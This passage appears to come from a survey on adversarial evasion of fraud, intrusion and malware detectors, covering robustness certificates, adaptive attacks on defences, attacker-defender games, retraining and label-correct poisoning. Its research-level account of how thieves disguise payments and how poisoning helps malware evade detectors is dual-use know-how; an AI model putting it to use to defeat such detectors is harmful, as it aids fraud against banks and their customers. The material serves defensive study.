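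Deeper trees need an extra variable for each leaf. In every tree, exactly one leaf variable equals 1, and it must match the answers along the path to that leaf. The program can also include domain rules, such as the rule that a payment has exactly one card type, as long as they are linear equations or inequalities. Zaro used this method for the network certificates described earlier.

### Why exact proof can be slow

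Kantchelian and colleagues show that finding an evasion is NP-complete, so a method that was fast for every tree ensemble could also solve a large class of hard problems quickly. They use 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list, such as "x or not y or z", holds. For a list of m clauses, they build one tree per clause, which adds 1 if the clause holds and subtracts m if it doesn't. The total is above 0 only if every clause holds, so finding an input with a positive score solves the 3-SAT problem.

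*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) puts the time for an exact check of K trees, with at most n leaves each and d features, at

min{ O(nᴷ), O((2Kn)ᵈ) }

With 100 trees of eight leaves each, nᴷ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. If the model uses only three features, the other expression is about four billion, which a computer can handle, but it is multiplied by 1,600 with each added feature.

Solvers can usually avoid checking most of these combinations. Kantchelian and colleagues found exact minimum evasions for ordinary boosted trees and random forests that recognised handwritten digits. But once they had hardened the boosted trees with adversarial boosting, the solver did not finish within a day on a six-core machine. If the solver runs out of time, the input gets no certificate, even if no evasion exists.

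Verifying the robustness of tree ensembles is NP-complete in general, even when every tree has only one test. One way around this is to train models that are easier to verify. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) identifies a restricted class of ensembles whose robustness can be verified in polynomial time.

### Limiting how many votes an attacker can change

A detector can also be built so that its robustness is easy to prove. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*, consider an attacker who can change at most b features, each by any amount. They divide the features at random into 2b + 1 groups and train one tree on each group. Each feature belongs to only one group, so changing b features can affect at most b trees, which leaves a majority unaffected.

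The untouched trees also have to be right. For b = 2 there are five trees, and the number of changes a flagged fraud can undergo and still be flagged depends on how the trees vote.

| Votes for fraud | Votes for legitimate | Changes it can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |

Each changed vote narrows the gap by two, so the certificate is half the gap, rounded down. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) proves this rule for any type of model. Their version also covers an attacker who has tampered with the same features in the training data.

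Calzavara and colleagues repeat the random division many times and combine the trees into one forest. They tested it on 4,600 emails with 57 features, where always guessing the more common class gives 61% accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, no changes | One feature changed | Two features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 96% | 58% | 18% |
| Partitioned for b = 1 | 93% | 81% | 34% |
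| Partitioned for b = 3 | 90% | 83% | 75% |
| Partitioned for b = 5 | 86% | 83% | 77% |

Building the detector for a stronger attacker than the one in the test helped, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered emails. With b = 5 there are 11 groups of about five features, so each tree has little to learn from. The method suits data in which many separate features reveal fraud, and would do badly if most of the information were in two or three features.

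To certify an input quickly, they count how many trees test each feature on the path that the input follows, and add up the counts for the b most-used features. If that sum plus the number of trees that were already wrong is less than half the forest, the input is safe. The test assumes that every affected tree changes its vote, so it can fail to certify a robust input but never certifies one that isn't robust. On a breast-cancer dataset with two changed features, it guaranteed an accuracy of 87.6% for a forest built for b = 3, close to the true 90.0%. For a forest built for b = 1, it guaranteed nothing, although the true accuracy was 67.0%.

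A bank would have to group its features more carefully than a random method does, because one extra purchase changes several counts and averages. If these are in different groups, a single action can corrupt several trees. Putting all the columns that one action affects in the same group would allow b to be measured in actions instead of columns. But some aggregates respond to many different actions, and grouping everything they connect might leave too few groups for a useful vote.

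### Hiding features at random

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, get a similar guarantee from one model. They show it many copies of an input, each with only k of the d features visible, and take a majority vote. If the attacker has changed only a few features, most copies hide all of them. Changing ρ features can shift the share of votes for any class by at most

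Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. The fraction is the chance that a copy shows none of the changed features.

For a detector that uses 5 of 40 features at a time, changing two features gives Δ = 0.24. A fraud flagged by more than 74% of the votes is therefore still flagged by a majority, whichever two features the attacker changes. Guaranteeing this against four changes would require about 93% of the votes. With five changes, Δ is above 0.5, so even a unanimous vote cannot be certified. Using fewer features at a time lowers Δ but gives the model less information.

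The program estimates the vote share from a random sample of copies, so the certificate holds only with a stated probability, which a larger sample can raise. When Levine and Feizi tested the method on images of handwritten digits, copies showing 45 of the 784 pixels gave about 97% accuracy, and more than half the images were certified against any change to eight pixels. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so hiding most of them lowers accuracy less than hiding most of a payment's fields might.

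Hammoudeh and Lowd compared their partitioned ensembles with an improved version of random ablation. Partitioning raised the median certificate from one feature to four on a tabular weather dataset, and from one to three on a tabular dataset of house prices. It was also up to 3,000 times faster, because ablation can require 100,000 evaluations to certify one prediction. Ablation's training method also generally doesn't work with tree ensembles.

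### Certificates for network traffic

Recent work on traffic classifiers mostly uses randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of an input with random noise added and takes a majority vote. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, the noisy copies of the original and altered inputs look alike, so the votes can't differ much. Because the method uses only the classifier's outputs, it can work with tree ensembles as well as neural networks.

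Traffic is difficult for this method because attackers can combine different kinds of change. Padding or delaying a packet alters a number, while inserting a dummy packet alters the sequence. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, presented in August 2025) accounts for all three changes when creating the noisy copies. In tests on six traffic classifiers and two datasets, it gave stronger guarantees than earlier methods. Its guarantee is also more useful than a limit on the distance between two rows, because it is defined by what an attacker does to packets.

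Payments also mix numbers and categories. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a joint guarantee for inputs with both continuous and discrete parts. An attacker can change both parts at once, so a separate guarantee for each isn't enough.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) applies smoothing to detectors built on large language models and adds noise to only part of the input. Such a certificate covers changes only to that part. All these methods run the classifier many times per decision, which would be a heavy load on a busy network, especially with a model as slow as the language model that Atif and Ali tested.

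### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate is useful only if it is based on accurate estimates of the attacker's costs. The invented payment is certified against a thief with a $30 budget, assuming that waiting costs the thief $2 a minute. If waiting actually costs $0.50 a minute, the thief can evade the detector for $8, and the certificate is useless even though the proof is correct for the assumed cost.

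A detector's robustness depends on the type of budget the attacker has as well as its size. Kantchelian and colleagues hardened their digit classifier against attackers who could change up to 28 pixels by any amount. The classifier became much harder to evade by changing a few pixels, but easier to evade under the other three distances they measured, including L-infinity. A certificate that a detector withstands a few large changes does not show that it withstands small changes to every feature.

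The proof may also wrongly assume that an attacker can't change a certain feature, such as the size of a server's replies. An operator who doubts this assumption can let the feature vary and run the solver again to see how many certificates still hold. Feature partitioning avoids this mistake because its guarantee covers changes to any b features, including those the operator thought an attacker couldn't change.

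A certificate covers only altered versions of an input that the detector already flags, so it does not cover new kinds of attack, such as the families that Zaro left out of training. The share of certified attacks also does not measure false alarms, since a detector that flagged every input would have every attack certified.

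## Do defences hold when the attacker adapts to them?

A certificate rules out every attack within a stated budget, but most defences don't have one. The evidence for them is usually that some attack failed, which may only be because it wasn't designed to get around that defence. A defence-aware attacker studies a fixed defence and looks for changes that defeat both it and the model. Over a longer period, the defender may also retrain the detector on recent data while the attacker tries to keep up.

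### The lesson from image research

Image researchers learned early that a defence can survive a test attack and still be weak. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered images. Researchers who proposed new defences then began to test them with attacks designed for their own method. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen such defences and got around all of them. Some of the original tests had attacked only part of the defence. Others had searched for the wrong thing, so progress in the search didn't bring the input closer to getting through.

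This work set the standard that an attack has to target the whole system, including any filter in front of the model, and has to be tailored to the defence, because no ready-made attack worked on all thirteen defences. A defence-aware attacker can always fall back on an ordinary attack, so a defence-aware test should do at least as much damage as an ordinary one. If it does less, the search for attacks was too weak for the result to count as evidence for the defence.

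The thirteen defences faced attackers with free, unlimited access to the model, which a card thief doesn't have. A defence that fails this test might still stop most real fraud, but its original evaluation is no reason to believe that it does.

Research on tabular data rarely tests defences against attackers who adapt to them. In the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, only 19 of 53 studies of attacks tested them against any defence, and 15 of those 19 tried just one. Adversarial training was the usual choice, and only one study included a detector of altered inputs. The review excluded papers that are mainly about defences, so it doesn't show how often researchers who propose a defence attack it properly.

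### Filters that look for altered traffic

An operator can leave the detector unchanged and add a filter that tries to recognise altered inputs. Debicha and colleagues built one for the IoT detectors that their surrogate attack had evaded. Each of its 13 sub-detectors uses one feature of a flow to estimate the probability that someone altered it. They trained the sub-detectors on altered flows and on unaltered benign and malicious ones, and gave more weight to those that caught more altered flows in a separate evaluation.

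They tried two ways of combining the estimates. The one they call Bayesian fusion amounts to a weighted average:

P = Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

where pᵢ is the estimate of sub-detector i and wᵢ is its weight. Dempster-Shafer combination multiplies the evidence, so sub-detectors that agree reinforce one another. If two equally trusted sub-detectors put the probability at 0.6 and 0.7, the average is 0.65, but multiplying gives 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.12), or 0.78.

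| Detector | Detection rate under attack, no filter | Bayesian fusion | Dempster-Shafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 49% | 68% | 68% |
| Decision tree | 52% | 60% | 63% |
| Random forest | 53% | 67% | 70% |
| XGBoost | 64% | 70% | 74% |

These are averages over four types of surrogate. Dempster-Shafer raised the detection rate in all 16 pairings of detector and surrogate. Bayesian fusion raised it in 15. In the other, where the attacker used a random forest as the surrogate, the decision tree's detection rate fell from 50% to 39%. This drop is odd because a filter placed in front of a detector should only add to what the detector catches. The two figures may come from different samples of altered traffic.

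The attacker in this test didn't adapt to the filter, which had been trained on flows altered by the same method the attacker used. A defence-aware attacker would build a surrogate of the filter as well as the detector and send only flows that passed both, so the gains of 6 to 19 percentage points are a best case. Five of the 13 sub-detectors use features that the attack never changes, such as the protocol, so they can't detect the alteration. Debicha and colleagues say that the filter preserves performance on clean traffic because it leaves the detector itself unchanged. But any benign flow that the filter blocks is a new false alarm, and they don't report how many there are. With the filter, each decision also takes about 2.3 times as long as with a single classifier.

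### A filter built around one attack

*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* reports much better figures in its study of an attack called PANDA. PANDA turns 235 packets into a square black-and-white picture, with one packet per row, and uses FGSM to change only the 32 columns that encode the gaps between packets. The autoencoder then rebuilds the picture well enough for the traffic to pass as benign.

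One of the two proposed filters flags a picture if at least 16% of the autoencoder's error falls in those 32 columns, where alterations concentrate it. It caught 38,947 of 39,058 altered pictures (99.7%) and wrongly flagged two unaltered ones. The other filter is a small autoencoder trained only on the timing of clean traffic. It caught 1,323 of 1,342 altered windows (98.6%), with one false alarm.

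The first filter did worse than its overall figures on port scans and service detection for one device, a smart light bulb, where it caught only 28% and 24% of the altered pictures. Its main test also used pictures that existed only in memory. Saving the traffic as real packets rounds the timestamps, which undoes most of the change. The second filter worked on these saved packets, but the intrusion detector might have caught many of them on its own.

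The researchers assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the filters and left defence-aware attacks to future work. They acknowledge that an attacker who altered other fields and kept the timing close to normal might get past both filters. The 99.7% therefore measures how well a filter recognises one attack whose patterns its designers already knew.

### A defence-aware test that was too weak

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, did test a defence-aware attacker. Their system runs six classifiers and gives each flow a suspicion score:

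score = α · entropy + β · disagreement + γ · anomaly

Entropy measures the classifiers' collective uncertainty, disagreement measures how much their outputs differ, and anomaly measures the distance from normal benign traffic. The system uses the anomaly value to estimate the broad type of attack, then chooses weights α, β and γ to suit that type. For suspicious flows, it also relies more on the classifiers that perform best against that type.

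Both attackers knew the whole design and tried to lower the suspicion score while keeping the flow misclassified. One started from benign flows and searched in random directions. The other started from flows altered with FGSM and used an approximate gradient. The table compares these two attacks with ordinary ones on the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset. Accuracy is the share of flows sorted correctly into seven classes, and the L2 version of PGD limits the straight-line distance a flow can be moved.

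| Attack | Accuracy, plain vote of the six classifiers | Accuracy, AMDS | Flagged by the suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.1% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| PGD, L-infinity | 95.5% | 93.4% | 1.8% |
| PGD, L2 | 83.4% | 80.5% | 14.0% |
| Defence-aware, random search | 97.9% | 96.1% | 5.0% |
| Defence-aware, approximate gradient | 95.8% | 94.4% | 3.1% |

The test that gave 94.4% accuracy against an attacker with full knowledge fails the simple check, because ordinary PGD with an L2 limit, which Olukola and Rahimi themselves call weak, did far more damage than either defence-aware attack. Neither defence-aware attack lowered the suspicion score at all. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that the three signals may pull the attacker in conflicting directions. A poor search is the more likely explanation, because one of the thirteen image defences relied on a similar conflict between two tests, and Tramèr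 and colleagues still found images that passed both.

The suspicion score also contributed little, since it flagged only 3.1% of the flows in the strongest defence-aware test, and the plain vote did better than AMDS in every row. The published attack success rate of 4.2% matches the plain vote's error rate, whereas AMDS got 5.6% of flows wrong. AMDS was clearly more accurate, at 69.5% compared with 51.8%, on two other attacks that add noise or a small fixed shift to every feature. The trade-off was lower accuracy on clean traffic, at 96.3% compared with 98.3%. Olukola and Rahimi state that two attack variants don't amount to a guarantee.

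### Detection as a game

So far the defence has been fixed. elShehaby and Matrawy, among others, have studied detectors that change over time. The idea of a contest between attacker and defender goes back to the spam-filtering game of Dalvi and colleagues. In that game the spammer works out which camouflage takes the least effort to get past an ordinary filter, and the defender then works out the best filter against that camouflage. When a message looks legitimate, the new filter also adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into it.

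Each move is a best response to the other side's last move. The spammer assumes the defender hasn't noticed the camouflage, and the defender assumes the spammer believes it is unnoticed. Such a sequence may never settle, as a version of the invented payment shows. The payment is worth $200 to the thief, who can disguise it by changing the email domain and device for $21 or the email domain and card for $31. The bank has enough investigators to review every payment from an unfamiliar device or every payment with an unfamiliar card, but not both, and a review always uncovers the fraud.

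| | Thief changes email and device | Thief changes email and card |
|---|---|---|
| Bank reviews unfamiliar devices | Thief loses $21, bank loses nothing | Thief gains $169, bank loses $200 |
| Bank reviews unfamiliar cards | Thief gains $179, bank loses $200 | Thief loses $31, bank loses nothing |

If the bank reviews devices, the thief should change the card. The bank should then review cards, so the thief should go back to changing the device, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

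In a Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a policy and the attacker then responds. This is often closer to reality, because a bank can't rebuild its detector for every payment, but a thief can change the next attempt. Adversarial training has the same order of moves.

If the bank commits to one kind of review, the thief picks the other disguise and the bank loses $200. The bank does better to choose at random for each payment, reviewing the device with probability q and the card otherwise. The thief then expects to make 200(1 − q) − 21 dollars by changing the device and 200q − 31 dollars by changing the card. If q is 0.52, these come to $75 and $73, so the thief changes the device and the bank's expected loss is 200 × 0.48, or $96. That is about half the original loss, even though the thief knows q. This works only if the thief can't find out which review applies to a particular payment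 and the bank knows the disguise costs well enough to choose q.

### Retraining makes old knowledge stale

In practice, defenders usually respond by retraining on recent data. elShehaby and Matrawy tested how quickly this weakens an attack. They used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a dataset recorded over several days, and retrained three detectors daily on a random mixture of new and earlier traffic. The attacker had full knowledge of the first day's model and used it to attack on the same day, one day later and two days later. One detector is a support vector machine (SVM), here a linear model that leaves the widest possible gap between the two classes. The table gives detection rates under PGD.

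| Detector | No attack | Same day | After one retraining | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| SVM | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The detectors recovered even though none of the new training data contained altered flows. Retraining changed the model's weights, and the attack had been tailored to the old ones.

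The convolutional network's 92.0% overstates how well it performed. The researchers altered the whole test set, including the benign flows, and precision on that day fell to 55%, which implies that the network flagged about three-quarters of the benign flows. An intruder trying to hide wouldn't alter other people's traffic, so this part of the result is weak evidence about evasion.

The attacker also never updated the attack. An attacker who learned the new model each day would get the same-day results again, so the experiment measures how long knowledge of a model stays useful, not how two sides adapt to each other. The SVM's complete recovery may be partly due to the benchmark, where different days contain different attacks, so one retraining can change a model more than it would on a quieter network. Retraining can also make a model misclassify an input that the old model handled correctly.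 elShehaby and Matrawy expect retraining to make no difference to blind changes, such as random padding, because those never depended on the model.

### When the detector learns from fraud it missed

Retraining also carries a risk, because a fraud that gets through is recorded as a legitimate payment and the next version of the detector learns from it. Evasion then poisons the training data, even though the attacker never changes that data directly.

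In *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), Paladini, Monti, Carminati and colleagues simulated an adaptive attacker over two months of real transfers from an Italian bank, with synthetic frauds added. The attack extends the surrogate attack on bank transfers described earlier. The attacker controls the accounts of 30 customers and plans transfers that fit each customer's habits. After each success, the attacker waits for the bank to retrain its detector, then tries larger or more frequent transfers. If the bank flags a single fraud, it freezes that customer's account.

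The table shows the results for the greediest of three strategies, with retraining every two weeks. The black-box attacker had some of the victims' past payments and an older dataset for training an XGBoost surrogate.

| Detector | False-positive rate before the attack | Customers protected, black-box | Stolen, black-box | Stolen, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 9.4% | 84% | €62,549 | €279,612 |
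| Random forest | 7.3% | 91% | €65,107 | €347,093 |
| XGBoost | 5.0% | 71% | €264,530 | €468,046 |
| Logistic regression | 4.9% | 70% | €238,913 | €871,092 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | 60% | €273,443 | €488,120 |
| SVM | 4.4% | 57% | €349,876 | €1,029,231 |

The two detectors that lost least to the black-box attacker also raised the most false alarms. Part of their advantage may therefore come from a stricter threshold, and a bank that could tolerate only a 1% false-alarm rate would probably lose more with any of the six detectors.

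Retraining weekly instead of every two weeks made little difference overall, except when the neural network faced an attacker with full knowledge. In that case, the amount stolen rose from €461,355–€555,422 to €728,843–€913,697. Fresh data evidently doesn't protect a bank if the attacker supplies some of it and can copy each new model.

It is hard to tell how much of the theft was due to poisoning, because the attackers with limited knowledge, whose thefts grew by 21% to 128% a week, had planned to raise their amounts anyway. A missed fraud also helps the attacker before any retraining, because it becomes part of the customer's history. A successful €2,000 transfer raises the customer's average, so the next one looks less unusual. This is easier for a fraudster than shifting a whole model, which Lunghi and colleagues thought impractical.

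The simulation also favours the attacker by assuming that only the detector can discover fraud, so customers never complain, even after losing thousands of euros. In practice, complaints would stop some attacks and correct the labels, though often only after a delay, and small thefts could go unnoticed for longer.

### Retraining on frauds that haven't happened yet

Paladini and colleagues then gave the bank a defence. Each time the bank retrains its detector, it takes random legitimate transfers and changes the details that a thief can't easily copy, such as the recipient's account, the network address and the session. It doesn't change the amount or time, because a careful thief would imitate those. The bank keeps the altered transfers that fool the current detector, labels them as fraud, and trains the detector again.

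This is adversarial training inside a repeated contest. The researchers tested it against an attacker who knew every detail, including the defence, and it cut the amount that attacker stole by 18% to 84% for five of the six detectors. Against attackers with limited knowledge, XGBoost stopped the attack almost completely, and the random forest protected at least 96% of customers. The active-learning detector gained less, and in some tests the attacker stole more than before.

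False positive rates were already high, and they rose by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate payments, a 50% rise would add 2,500 false alarms per 100,000 legitimate payments. The fully informed attacker also adapted only partly to the defence. It had an exact copy of the defended detector and sent nothing that the copy would flag, but it still planned transfers by the same rules as before. An attacker who searched for new kinds of transfer might have stolen more. The test is still better evidence than one in which the attacker doesn't know that the defence exists.

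### Poisoning with correct labels

Checking every label before retraining wouldn't remove the risk. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied a related problem in which the attacker contributes harmless programs to a malware detector's training data. The programs are correctly labelled but all contain the same unusual pattern. The detector may learn to associate the pattern with harmless software, and the attacker then adds it to malware.

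Between 74% and 100% of the malware with the pattern evaded the classifier alone after poisoning, but most of it would have done so without poisoning. On a set of Android apps, malware with a pattern limited to 50 features evaded the classifier in 71% to 72% of cases without poisoning. Adding 4,000 poisoned apps to a training set of about 45,000 raised this to 87% to 88%. With patterns of 200 or more features, the success rate without poisoning was already about 95% or higher, so poisoning could add little. On a set of Windows programs with the smallest pattern, poisoning raised the success rate with two types of surrogate and slightly lowered it with the third.

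The result changed when the defender added a drift detector, which picks out inputs that don't resemble the training data, and had people inspect the 500 most unusual. Making the pattern larger could now lower the attacker's success, because it made the malware look unusual. Adding more poison could also lower it. The drift detector uses an autoencoder, which has to keep the poisoned programs apart to rebuild them, and so pushes some of them away from the centre of the harmless class. Other detector designs gave less protection.

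Such a check requires a lot of reviewing. The 500 programs were 8% of the Windows set and 12% of the Android set, while banks can review closer to 0.1% of payments. Yang and colleagues also planned each pattern against a classifier or an autoencoder, but never both together, so an attacker who accounts for the whole defence might do better.

### Limiting attempts and hiding the details

A defender can also make adapting harder without changing the model. The account freeze in the bank simulation is one example. If each transfer gets through with probability s and the bank freezes the account at the first alert, the expected number of successful transfers is

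s / (1 − s)

provided that the attempts are independent and the attacker keeps going. With s at 90%, the thief expects nine successes per account. At 80% it is four, and at 50% only one. A modest improvement in the detector therefore prevents a great deal of theft when an alert ends the attack, and much less when the thief can carry on.

Limits on retries matter for the same reason. In Cartella and colleagues' production test, 13.6% of altered transactions got through. If attempts were independent, a fraudster would have about a 35% chance of at least one success in three tries, and about 77% in ten. Blocking a card after a failure forces the fraudster to get another one, but it wouldn't have stopped FRAUD-RLA, which in effect used a new card for each try. The bank would have to link attempts through something they share, such as a device or a recipient. elShehaby and Matrawy describe similar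 network defences that check series of queries for suspicious patterns.

How much secrecy helps depends on what is hidden. In Paladini and colleagues' simulation, an attacker who knew the features and the retraining schedule did no better overall than one who knew neither, so hiding them does little to protect a bank. Knowing the exact model helped the attacker far more, multiplying the amount stolen by 4.7 to 6.3 against the random forest. Part of the protection from hiding the model comes from hiding its threshold, because an attacker who doesn't know the threshold has to leave a safety margin, which makes some disguises use more of the attacker's budget.

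A bank could go further and vary the threshold at random. Suppose the threshold for the invented payment is either 0.35 or 0.5, with equal probability. The $21 disguise, which scores 0.40, now gets through half the time, so a thief with $200 at stake expects to make $79 from it. The $31 disguise scores 0.25 and always gets through, for a profit of $169. The random threshold therefore only makes the thief spend another $10, while the bank now flags half of the honest payments that score between 0.35 and 0.5.

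Randomness is also a weak defence against anyone who can repeat an attempt. Several of the thirteen image defences made random choices, but an attacker with unlimited access can average out the randomness over many runs. A thief can, more simply, resubmit the same payment. If the bank draws a new threshold every time, the $21 disguise has an 87.5% chance of getting through at least once in three tries. Drawing the threshold once for each card and keeping it would prevent this, because resubmitting the payment would give the same result.
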